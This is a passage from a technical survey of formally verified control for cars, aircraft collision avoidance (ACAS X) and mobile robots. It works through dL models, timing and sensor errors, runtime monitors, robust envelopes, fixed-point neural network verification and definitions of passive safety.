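       ∪  {d′ = −v, v′ = a  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≤ v²/(2B)}
```

Both lines of the plant describe the same motion, but each applies on only one side of the braking point. When the car reaches that point, the first line has to stop, and the controller runs before the second can start. The controller can then only brake, so the proof of d ≥ 0 succeeds without using T.

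Without the second line, the model would have the same flaw as the cruise-control example, and a controller that always accelerates would pass. But even the correct model assumes perfect event detection, which is easy to overlook because the formula doesn't include a sensor. Platzer (2018), in *Events & Responses*, warns that this assumption may make event-triggered systems impossible to build.

Suppose a computer applies this rule every 0.1 seconds, with A = 2 m/s² and B = 5 m/s². When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 40.001 metres from the obstacle, the rule permits acceleration. By the next check the car is 37.99 metres away and needs 40.80 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s. The time-triggered condition G would have required 42.81 metres to permit acceleration.

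The time-triggered proof needs only a maximum interval, T, but proving that a system reaches its goal also requires a minimum. In an example from *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020), the environment must let between T/2 and T seconds pass in each round. Without that minimum, the environment could keep making the rounds shorter, and the car might never reach its goal.

### Commands that arrive late

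If each command takes 0.4 seconds to reach the wheels and the controller still runs every 0.1 seconds, a car that is already accelerating may keep accelerating for 0.5 seconds before it can brake. The threshold for accelerating at 20 m/s therefore rises from 42.81 to 54.35 metres, the same as for T = 0.5 without a delay.

Four commands are on their way at any moment, and the car will carry them out whatever the controller decides next. How much room it needs depends on what they are:

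| Commands under way at 20 m/s | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to accelerate next |
|---|---|---|
| full acceleration | 51.42 m | 54.35 m |
| full braking | 40.00 m | 42.53 m |

At 45 metres, a car is safe if the pending command is to brake but will crash if it is to accelerate. The old invariant, d ≥ v²/(2B), doesn't distinguish these cases, so the new one has to include the pending commands. The simplest way is to predict the distance and speed at the end of the delay and require room to stop from there. Since the car never reverses, if it hasn't reached the obstacle by the end of the delay, it didn't reach it earlier. The rest of the old proof still works with the predicted state in place of the current one.

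If the delay varies, the model must include both the shortest and the longest delay. The worst case is a brake command that arrives late, followed by an acceleration command that arrives early.

### Readings with errors

A hybrid program can model inaccurate sensors by letting each reading take any value near the true one. For errors of up to 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s, the statements are

```
dₘ := *; ?(d − 0.5 ≤ dₘ ≤ d + 0.5);  vₘ := *; ?(v − 0.2 ≤ vₘ ≤ v + 0.2)
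```

The controller receives only the readings dₘ and vₘ, so it must allow for the obstacle being half a metre closer than the reading and the car moving 0.2 m/s faster. With T = 0.1 and no delay, the distance reading must be at least 44.15 metres when the speed reading is 20 m/s. Sensor error accounts for 1.33 metres of this, including 0.83 from the speed error. With the 0.4-second delay and acceleration under way, the requirement rises to 55.79 metres. Sensor errors alone don't change the invariant, because it concerns the true state and full braking is always allowed.

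Reachability analysis can handle sensor errors in a similar way. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the error takes the worst value within fixed limits at every moment. For a neural controller, it bounds the output over all the readings that the true state could produce. It then computes the states from which some sequence of errors could lead to failure before a time limit. One example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s while a network estimates its position and heading from camera images.

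Lin and colleagues argue that assuming a bounded error loses no generality, because the limits can always be made wide enough to cover every error met in deployment, though wider limits give more cautious results. That is true in hindsight, but engineers have to choose the limits before deployment.

### Monitoring what nobody can measure

Inaccurate sensors also make it harder to notice that the model is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend the monitors of ModelPlex to this problem. They model an imperfect actuator as one that receives a command u but applies some value within Δ of u. The monitor cannot measure the applied value, so it has to check whether any value in that range would explain the observed motion. If a car's controller commands braking at 5 m/s² and Δ is 0.5, the car's speed should fall by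 0.45 to 0.55 m/s in a tenth of a second.

When sensors have errors, a monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one can miss a fault. For example, brakes that should decelerate a car at exactly 5 m/s² might achieve only 3 m/s² on a wet road. The speed readings would fall by about 0.3 m/s per cycle instead of 0.5. But each reading may be off by 0.2 m/s, so the monitor has to accept any drop between 0.1 and 0.9 m/s, and the car can hit the obstacle without triggering an alarm.

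Mitsch and Platzer describe the task as drawing indirect conclusions from how the measurable quantities develop over time. For the car, a monitor could keep the range of true speeds that agrees with every reading so far. Suppose the readings are 20, 19.7, 19.4 and 19.1 m/s. The first allows speeds from 19.8 to 20.2. According to the model, these should drop to between 19.3 and 19.7, and the second reading rules out everything below 19.5. After the third reading, only 19.2 remains possible. No possible speed remains after the fourth, so the monitor raises the alarm after 0.3 seconds.

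Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback preserves the invariant if it replaces a forbidden command before the command reaches the actuators. For alarms raised because the plant has departed from the model, their theorem assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that agreed with the model. A real controller cannot return to that state, so the envelope has to include a margin for the time that detection takes.

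### Envelopes with no room for error

A safe envelope can be useless to a real controller. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber et al.) gives the example of a robot at distance p from a wall that directly sets its speed v towards the wall at least once every T seconds. The robot cannot reverse, and the envelope permits any speed with Tv ≤ p. At the wall, the only permitted speed is exactly 0, so the slightest error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still move the robot forward in every control cycle.

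They call an envelope *robust* if, in every state the controller may face, some permitted action stays safe under every error within given bounds. In game logic, this is

> init → [(sensor error; ctrlᵈ; output error; plant)*] safe

where the controller picks the action and an opponent picks the errors. A sufficient test needs only real arithmetic. For every state in the invariant and every possible reading, there must be an action that the envelope permits for that reading, and all disturbed versions of the action must be permitted in the true state. The test can fail for a robust envelope if the invariant includes states that the system never reaches.

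The check for a network replaces "there must be an action" with "the network's action must be such an action". A network therefore cannot pass if the envelope isn't robust, so testing the envelope first shows whether training a better network could help.

Letting the robot reverse makes its envelope robust, as long as the error in v is at most half the top speed. Teuber and colleagues then verified the controller v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10) with T = 1 and errors of up to 0.25 in both p and v. At the wall, the controller commands a velocity of −0.5. If the sensor places the wall 0.25 too far away, the command is −0.256, and the worst actuator error raises the actual velocity only to −0.006, so the robot doesn't move into the wall.

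The cruise-control envelope from the original VerSAILLE study failed the robustness test. It guaranteed safety as long as braking at exactly −B would avoid a crash, but real brakes are not that precise. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved in KeYmaera X that the new version is safe and robust.

The car's envelope has the same defect, because near the edge it permits only −5 m/s². Planning for braking of 4.5 m/s² fixes this too, just as it earlier gave a computed invariant some slack. A controller that commands braking of 4.75 m/s² near the edge can then be off by 0.25 m/s² in either direction.

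### Networks in fixed-point arithmetic

Unlike the other errors, rounding error has a bound that a program can prove. This bound is necessary because most network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that, for the same reason, a certificate that small changes to an input won't alter a network's answer can fail when the network runs on a computer.

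Small embedded chips often use *fixed-point* numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. With 8 bits after the point, numbers are 1/256 apart, and cutting off the remaining digits causes an error of less than 0.004. A network performs thousands of operations, so these errors add up. The tool Daisy computes an upper bound on the total error and searches for short number formats that keep the total below a given limit.

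Teuber and colleagues' method first proves safety for the exact network with an output error of up to δ. Daisy then generates code whose rounding error is at most δ. They tried the method on two cruise-control networks and on two networks from a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. One cruise-control network outputs an acceleration, and the other chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating.

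| Network | δ | Verification, exact | Verification, with errors | Code generation | Clock cycles per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 1.0 | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 1.53 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.01 h | 579 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 25⁻³ | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 1.73 h | 655 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 1.82 h | 656 |

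The aircraft bound is written as 25⁻³, which equals 0.000064, but this may be a typo for 25 × 10⁻³, which equals 0.025. The aircraft networks needed 42-bit numbers, while the cruise controls needed only 32-bit numbers. This fits the smaller value better but doesn't prove it is the intended one.

Verifying the continuous cruise control took 4.6 times as long when errors were allowed for, so the paper's conclusion that errors add no significant overhead is too strong. Nine minutes is still acceptable for a check that is run once. At a clock rate of 100 MHz, every network in the table would compute its output in under 7 microseconds, which adds almost nothing to the delay.

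When a network chooses among a few actions, any error, however small, can flip the choice near the boundary between two of them. The proof therefore has to show that both actions are safe wherever a flip is possible.

Choosing a separate format for each number saved only 2% to 6% of the bits here. For the robot, whose proof tolerates an error of 0.25, Daisy could reduce the width from 32 bits to at most 17 and the running time from 68 cycles to 30. *Cost of Soundness in Mixed-Precision Tuning* (Isychev and Lohar, 2025) reports that tools with proved bounds are overly cautious when the error limit is tight. Tools that only measure errors on sample inputs work more consistently, but they exceeded the permitted error by up to nine orders of magnitude, so they cannot be used for a safety proof.

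In the cruise-control and aircraft studies, the errors affect only the output. Only the robot example also includes an inaccurate sensor. For the continuous cruise control, the generated code may use the whole allowance of 1.0 for rounding, which leaves nothing for imprecise brakes, so an engineer would have to divide δ between the two. The result still holds for unbounded time, whereas the earlier *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* combined fixed-point errors with reachability analysis only for bounded time.

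### A proved model of highway driving

The highway study by Prebet and colleagues covers other imperfections. It models two cars in one lane. The controlled car reacts at irregular intervals of at most T seconds, while the other car may change its acceleration at any moment. The controlled car's brakes may also vary in strength. The proof relies only on their guaranteed minimum strength and assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as any car can.

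The controlled car must therefore be able to stop at least a car length behind the place where the car ahead would stop. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the controlled car is guaranteed to brake at 3 m/s², and the car ahead can brake at up to 5 m/s². The controlled car then needs 66.7 metres to stop, and the car ahead can stop in 40. The gap has to be more than 26.7 metres plus a car length, before allowing for reaction time.

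The test for a proposed acceleration has three cases. If the car brakes at the guaranteed rate or harder, the rule above is enough. If it brakes more gently but will stop before its next turn, the test uses the stopping distance at that gentler rate. Otherwise the test adds the distance the car may cover before its next turn. The invariant has the same form but replaces T with the time left until the next turn.

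A second theorem covers the case where the controlled car is in front and a faster car approaches from behind. In a reference frame moving at the speed limit, both cars move backwards, and accelerating to the limit looks like braking to a stop. The first proof therefore also applies here, with braking and acceleration swapped. KeYmaera X checks all the proofs in the study in about three minutes.

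The first network had two layers of 256 units. In 1,000 simulated drives through ordinary traffic it never crashed, and the verifier then found the 14,917 unsafe regions mentioned earlier. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, simulations from these regions produced 3,593 crashes. Prebet and colleagues report these average rewards and crash rates for drives that began with room to stop:

| Traffic | Network alone | With a monitor | With a shield |
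|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| car ahead brakes hard | 5.44, 99.6% crashes | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

The shield picks the permitted action that the network ranks highest, so it can coast where the monitor would brake. In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, while the shield did not reduce it.

For the second network, Prebet and colleagues assumed that the brakes always work at full strength. They started 80% of the training runs in states with room to stop, and gave a car a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each round. This network also failed verification.

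### Where specification and simulator disagree

Prebet and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the simulator, which differed from the written specification in more than the meaning of "brake".

| Specification | Simulator |
|---|---|
| the car ahead may brake at full strength | a traffic-jam model drives the other cars, which almost never brake hard |
| the car's own brakes may be weaker than the maximum | they always work at full strength |
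| drives may start anywhere with room to stop | they appear to start in a small part of these states |
| motion is continuous | motion proceeds in time steps |
| speeds stay between zero and the limit | they occasionally fall outside this range |

The first three differences made training too easy, so the network never learned to allow for the worst case. The shield checks whether the world behaves as modelled and relies on its proof only while it does. The last difference would have failed this check and switched off the shield, so Prebet and colleagues had to relax the check.

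Time steps caused the crashes that happened even under full braking. A simulator that moves the car through each step at the speed it had at the start of that step overestimates the stopping distance. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after exactly 40 metres, but the simulator gives 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 with a hundred. If the car starts 40.5 metres from an obstacle, it therefore crashes in the simulation with ten steps per second and stops in time in the one with a hundred.

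Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but they acknowledge that the model can be wrong instead. They could decide because they had a written specification, which many projects lack. Their model assumes exact sensors, commands that take effect immediately, and exact arithmetic in the network.

### Measuring the bounds

All of these bounds except the one on rounding have to come from measurements. For T and the delay, an engineer should test the car's computer under its heaviest load, logging the time between decisions and the time from each command until the wheels respond. The proof has to use the longest times rather than the averages. A separate timer that applies the brakes whenever a decision is late can enforce T, so that this bound no longer depends on measurement alone.

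The braking rate must be tested with worn pads, a full load and a wet road. Sensor errors must be measured against a more accurate instrument at all relevant speeds and distances and in all kinds of weather. The car takes ten readings per second, so a hundred hours of driving yields 3.6 million readings, but far fewer independent observations. Errors in the same fog have the same cause, so a thousand foggy readings from one morning may count as a single observation.

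A half-metre limit on sensor error also applies only when the sensor detects the obstacle. Tests have to count missed objects separately, because a camera that fails to detect the obstacle makes a different kind of error.

The risks of the separate bounds failing add up. Suppose measurements show that each of four bounds (on timing, distance, speed and braking) fails at most once in 1,000 hours. The proof may then fail to apply up to four times in 1,000 hours, or once every 250 hours.

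## Aircraft collision avoidance, from ACAS X tables to neural networks

ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of imminent collisions, is the fullest test so far of separating a proved envelope from an unproved controller. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began ACAS X as a complete redesign of TCAS, the warning system that large passenger aircraft already carry. The new system's controller was at first a huge table of numbers. Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate the table, and both have been checked against the same envelope, which was proved in dL.

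ACAS X runs on one aircraft, the *ownship*, and tracks another, the *intruder*. It is designed to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which the two come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its 16 advisories concern only vertical motion, not turns, and include "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". It can also report "clear of conflict", which requires no action.

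A computer calculated the table in advance from a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for each advisory. A near collision counts as a large loss and every advisory as a small one, since pilots may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. The optimisation fills the table with an expected score for each advisory in each state. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest entries and issues the advisory with the best score, after correcting for factors such as the ground below.

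No table can prevent every near collision, because two aircraft that meet head-on at the same height may already be too close for any manoeuvre. Verification can instead check whether the table ever gives a bad advisory when a good one exists.

### The safe region of an advisory

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, first worked out when each advisory is safe, without using the table. They assume that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, that the intruder's vertical speed is constant, and that the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least g/4. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, they assume 3 seconds and g/3.

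Straight flight reduces the problem to two dimensions. If the intruder's path passes 300 feet to one side of the ownship, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a radius of 400 feet instead of 500, because 300² + 400² = 500².

Let r be the horizontal distance, s the closing speed, h the intruder's height above the ownship, and v the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder. An advisory consists of a climb rate u and a direction w, where w = 1 means "at least u" and w = −1 means "at most u". For a pilot who reacts immediately, and leaving out conditions on the constants, the model and the claim are

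```
advise  ≡  ?true  ∪  ((w := −1 ∪ w := 1); u := *; ?L)
fly     ≡  a := *; {r′ = −s, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  wv ≥ wu ∨ wa ≥ g/4}
claim   ≡  L → [(advise; fly)*] (|r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100)
```

The first option in "advise" keeps the old advisory, and the second picks any new one that passes the test L, the *safe region*. The evolution domain encodes the assumption that the pilot is already complying or accelerating towards compliance. The proof therefore doesn't cover a pilot who disobeys, which excludes cases like the 2002 Überlingen collision, where two aircraft collided after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

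To find L for a climb advisory, take the least that an obedient pilot can do, which is to accelerate at exactly g/4 up to the advised rate and then hold it. Let n(t) be the ownship's height on this path after t seconds, relative to its starting height. Every other obedient pilot will be at or above it, so the intruder is safe if it is always either far enough to the side or far enough below:

> for all t ≥ 0:  |r − st| > 500  or  h < n(t) − 100

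Jeannin and colleagues call this the *implicit* form of the region. Suppose the ownship is descending at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) and is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min. With g/4 rounded to 8 ft/s², n(t) is 4t² − 25t for the first 6.25 seconds and 25t − 156.25 after that. The aircraft sinks another 39 feet before it starts to rise, and after 6.25 seconds it is back at its starting height and climbing at the advised rate.

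An intruder in level flight is 10,000 feet away and closing at 800 ft/s. It comes within 500 feet horizontally after 11.875 seconds. By then the ownship is at least 140.6 feet above its starting height, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 40.6 feet above the ownship's starting height.

The *explicit* form gives the answer without a "for all". Its boundary for a climb advisory has up to four pieces, depending on which part of the forbidden zone around the ownship comes closest to the intruder. For ranges beyond 5,500 feet in this example, the piece that applies is

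> h < 25(r − 500)/800 − 256.25

At 10,000 feet this gives 40.6 again. At 8,000 feet it gives −21.9, so even an intruder at the ownship's height would be too close for this advisory.

The implicit form is suited to proofs, but checking billions of table entries calls for the explicit form. Jeannin and colleagues first tried to prove safety directly from the explicit form, which was much harder. Quantifier elimination could in theory convert the implicit form into the explicit one, but the problem has 18 variables, so they derived the explicit form by hand and proved in KeYmaera X that the two are equivalent.

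If the pilot in the example keeps descending at 25 ft/s for 5 seconds before reacting, the limit drops by 250 feet, and the intruder must be at least 209 feet below. The delayed model is stricter still because it allows the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction during the delay.

### Advisories that a later one can correct

The designers of ACAS X found this envelope too restrictive. Their system often starts with a mild advisory, such as "do not descend", and orders a climb only if the threat grows. The mild advisory may not be safe forever, but it doesn't have to be, because the system can strengthen it later.

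Jeannin and colleagues therefore call an advisory *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. Because the second advisory may reverse the first, the test uses both the lowest and the highest path that a pilot following the advisory could fly. The highest path depends on upper limits on vertical acceleration and vertical speed, typically g/2 and 10,000 ft/min. For a climb advisory, the lowest path continues with a stronger climb after the advisory changes, and the highest path continues with a reversal to a descent. The advisory passes if one of these paths stays clear of the intruder both before and after the change.

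The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it fixes the second advisory at the start. ACAS X can select that advisory later, based on how the pilot has flown.

One entry in the actual table fails even this looser test. The ownship descends at 2,000 ft/min, 300 feet below an intruder that descends at 3,000 ft/min. They are 1,500 feet apart and closing at only 90 ft/s, so they will spend 7 seconds within horizontal range of each other. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent advisory that ACAS X can issue later is 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder still catches up from above. An advisory to climb or not to descend would have left the ownship able to avoid the intruder.

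### Checking 648 billion states

Jeannin and colleagues tested a version of ACAS X called run 13, which stores scores for 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, direction and previous advisory. They evaluated the explicit conditions at these points in about eight days on ten 48-core computers. A state counts as a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the condition and some other advisory passes it. The ranges below cover 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration.

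| Condition on the advisory | States checked | Counterexamples | No advisory passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe if followed forever | about 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| safeable | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

An earlier comparison, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), reported a lower rate of counterexamples for the first condition. With a 3-second delay, 15.2 billion of all 648.6 billion states were counterexamples, or 2.3%. The other 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable", which includes states in which no advisory passes. The later comparison tested this condition only on the 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and nearly 8% of those were counterexamples.

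The second row matters more for safety, because later advisories resolved many of the first kind of counterexample when the full system was run on them. Safeable counterexamples make up between 0.005% and 0.14% of the states. Not all of them would lead to a collision, since the condition is stricter than necessary. The table's states also aren't equally likely in real traffic, so none of these percentages is a probability.

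The comparison tests the table very thoroughly, but it is not a proof. It assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft and ignores the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight. It also checks only the stored points, and between them interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points.

### What the developers did with the findings

In one counterexample from 2015, the ownship climbs at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descends at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s. If both kept their course, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off and receives no further advisory, the intruder comes down to within 67 feet of the ownship's height as the two meet.

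A major cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and Jeannin and colleagues report that the developers were improving that part of the system as a result. The later paper describes a similar case, which the developers had already found by simulation and were correcting in a new version. The developers tolerated some other counterexamples because avoiding them would have meant alerting pilots earlier and more often. The research team also turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system.

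In 2015 the two groups were discussing three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself:

- The optimisation could give advisories outside the region a prohibitive score.
- A ModelPlex monitor could replace an unsafe advisory just before it reaches the pilot.
- The existing corrections in flight could include a penalty for leaving the region.

A monitor would give the strongest guarantee, but it needs a safe advisory to substitute, and in more than ten billion of the stored states, no advisory meets either condition.

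At that time ACAS X was due to enter operation around 2020. The counts are for run 13, which the developers were already revising, so they may not hold for later versions. The safe regions don't depend on the version, because the proofs use symbols for g/4, the 500 feet and the other constants.

### Intruders that manoeuvre

Real intruders change course, often because their own pilots are trying to avoid the collision. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore models the encounter as a hybrid game. The ownship's opponent picks any advisory that passes the safe region's test, so the proof covers every such advisory. The ownship's pilot then picks an acceleration, and the intruder picks an acceleration of up to c in either direction. The intruder may change its choice any number of times before the pilot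 can respond. The game uses this order because ACAS X can measure the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

If the intruder accelerates at up to c, the pilot wins by accelerating at g/4 + c towards the advised rate. The ownship's acceleration relative to the intruder is then always at least g/4, which is all the original proof requires, so the original safe region remains valid. The ownship must be able to accelerate that hard. If its limit is g/2, the proof covers intruders that accelerate at up to g/4.

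A second version lets the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum, as long as it doesn't turn around. The advisory must then be safe for every speed in that range. In the worked example, this adds no further restriction if the maximum is 800 ft/s, because a slower intruder only gives the ownship more time to climb.

These strategies show that a safe response exists, but pilots couldn't always fly them. Under the first strategy, the aircraft keeps accelerating at c after reaching the advised rate, in case the intruder does the same. With c = g/8, that adds about 4,800 ft/min to its vertical rate in 20 seconds. The versions of the game with correctable advisories limit the climb rate, but they are event-triggered, so the pilot must react at the exact moment the relative rate reaches a limit.

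In two of the seven models, the pilot also gives an estimate of the intruder's maximum acceleration, which the intruder may not exceed. The formula as printed allows an estimate of zero, which leaves the intruder no permitted move and makes the formula trivially true. The proofs avoid this by setting the estimate to the real limit c, so the strategy is sound even though the formula alone guarantees less than it seems to.

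Allowing for both a manoeuvring intruder and correctable advisories made the proof much longer. It has 2,782 steps and takes 23 minutes to check, compared with 163 steps and 18 seconds for the simplest of the seven proofs.

### Neural networks in place of the table

Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer trained neural networks to approximate the ACAS X table because networks need less storage and computing time. Teuber and colleagues used VerSAILLE and Mosaic to check eight of these networks against the envelope of Jeannin and colleagues. These networks choose among nine vertical advisories, whereas the ACAS Xu networks command turns. There is one network for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", and each network has six layers of 45 ReLU units.

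The analysis covered intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 ft/s, and conflicts between 6 and 40 seconds away.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
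| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

The first counterexample for each unsafe network took between 2 and 83 minutes to find, and the rest of the time went into finding all the others. The regions differ in size, so their number doesn't measure danger.

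In one case the network reversed the ownship's advisory from a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min to a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. Late reversals are dangerous because they leave little time to build separation in the new direction. An aircraft that climbs at 25 ft/s and reverses at g/3 needs 4.7 seconds to reach a descent of 25 ft/s, and by then it is back at its starting height. After six seconds it is only 33 feet below that height. Had it kept climbing, it would have been 150 feet above it, enough to clear an intruder that began at the same height.

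This study used the simplest envelope, which requires every new advisory to be safe forever and assumes that the pilot reacts immediately. The designers of ACAS X had rejected the requirement as too strict. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be advisories that a later one would correct, although six seconds leave little time for that. The assumption of an immediate reaction weakens the two positive results, since a 5-second delay moved the limit by 250 feet in the worked example.

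The two safe networks don't make the whole system safe, because each is used only while its advisory is in force. If the network for "do not descend" issues a climb advisory, the system switches to the network for that climb, which is one of the six that failed.

The analysis omits "clear of conflict", so a network that goes too long without issuing an advisory would still pass. The table sometimes had the same fault. In a case from 2015, the ownship climbs at 10,000 ft/min towards an intruder 800 feet higher, with about 7 seconds until they meet, and the table issues no advisory. If the pilot eased the climb to 8,000 ft/min, the two aircraft would meet at almost exactly the same height.

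The restriction to level flight also matters, because Teuber and colleagues found near collisions even for the two safe networks when the intruder climbs or descends. In one near collision, the network advised "do not climb" and then advised climbing at 1,500 ft/min or more. Their search wasn't exhaustive, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. They also interpreted the advised rates as relative to the intruder's vertical speed, and the results might differ if the rates are absolute.

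The game proof narrows this gap slightly. If one of the two safe networks issues an advisory while the intruder is level and the intruder then starts to manoeuvre, the pilot can still avoid a collision by accelerating harder, as in the game. But the network proofs don't cover the next advisory, because the intruder would no longer be level. The follow-up study by Teuber, Lohar and Beckert extended the two positive results to fixed-point code.

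## What safety means for robots among moving obstacles

No controller can prevent a collision when somebody walks into a robot that is standing still in a corner, so a theorem that the robot never collides with anything would be false. The car proofs avoided this problem because the obstacle never moved. For a robot among people and vehicles, somebody first has to decide which collisions count as the robot's fault, and the proof then rules out only those.

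*On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) covers two definitions of safety in dL. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) extends the work to four definitions. Their robot drives forwards along circular arcs on a flat floor.

### Four definitions of safety

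Let p be the robot's position, v its speed and o an obstacle's position, so that ‖p − o‖ is the distance between them. As before, the robot accelerates at up to A, brakes at B and makes a decision at least once every T seconds.

| Definition | What must hold in every reachable state | Assumptions about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | ‖p − o‖ > 0 | they never move |
| Passive safety | v ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0 | their speed is at most V |
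| Passive friendly safety | v ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > V²/(2Bₒ) + τV | they also react within τ seconds and can brake at Bₒ |
| Passive orientation safety | v ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0, unless the obstacle was out of view and the robot stayed within its view | their speed is at most V, and those out of view keep clear |

**Passive safety** requires the robot to stop before any contact. Obstacles may change speed and direction instantly, several times between two of the robot's decisions. If everything that moves in a room is passively safe, nothing collides, because a collision needs at least one moving object. But a passively safe robot may stop in front of a loaded forklift that can no longer avoid it.

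**Passive friendly safety** also requires the robot to leave the forklift room to react and stop. The proof must show that after every run of the robot, the obstacle has some way to stop without contact. The formula combines a box and a diamond, as [robot]⟨obstacle⟩.

Mitsch and colleagues use a different obstacle model for each half. While the robot is driving, obstacles can stop or turn instantly, which is the worst case for the robot. Instant stops and turns would make the claim in the second half trivial, so there the obstacle moves in a straight line and changes speed gradually. The printed model doesn't limit how hard the obstacle may brake, but the proof uses braking at Bₒ, so the proof supports the intended claim.

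An earlier version under the same title, by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), requires the gap even while the robot is standing still. No robot could guarantee this, because a person can walk right up to a stationary robot. The 2017 version requires the gap only while the robot is moving.

**Passive orientation safety** is for robots that cannot see in all directions. Under passive safety, a person close behind the robot can force it to stop, even if driving on would increase the distance. The new definition makes the robot responsible only for obstacles that it could see when it chose its current curve. In return, it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it saw. If its field of view has the angle γ, in radians, an arc of radius r leaves that field exactly when the robot has turned by γ. The robot must therefore satisfy

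> γ|r| > v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

This definition suits roads with lanes. Elsewhere, two robots with narrow forward views could both satisfy it and still collide when their paths cross.

### What each assumption costs

For example, a robot might drive at 1 m/s, accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², and make a decision every 0.05 seconds. For static safety, it may accelerate only if the car's condition G holds with a strict inequality, so ‖p − o‖ must exceed the right-hand side of the last formula, which is 0.60 metres here. For passive safety, the robot must also allow for the obstacle's movement while it stops. If the robot accelerates until its next decision and then brakes, it stops after T + (v + AT)/B = 1.1 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.1 metres in that time, which raises the distance to 1.70 metres.

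For passive friendly safety, suppose the person takes half a second to react and then slows down at 1 m/s². The person travels half a metre while reacting and another half metre while stopping, so the robot needs 2.70 metres.

| Definition | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Top speed for accelerating, 1.25 m from the nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.60 m | 1.48 m/s |
| Passive | 1.70 m | 0.77 m/s |
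| Passive friendly | 2.70 m | 0.13 m/s |

If the passive robot accelerates from 1.71 metres away, it may stop less than a centimetre from a person who is still walking at full speed.

The formula is correct, but the 2016 version's table for moving obstacles repeats the results for stationary ones, so it gives the passive distance for these values as 0.61 metres. A robot that accelerated from that distance could hit the person while still moving at 0.78 m/s.

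The assumed top speed V strongly affects the required distance. For somebody running at 3 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking, the passive distance is 3.90 metres and the passive friendly distance is 9.90 metres. If the same V applied to every obstacle, the robot would have to keep this far from walls too, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version for any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed.

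For passive orientation safety, the robot must keep 1.70 metres from every obstacle it can see. With a 60-degree field of view, it also must not choose a curve with a radius below 0.58 metres. The model assumes unlimited sensor range within the field of view, so a real sensor would need a range of at least 1.70 metres.

### The dynamic-window planner

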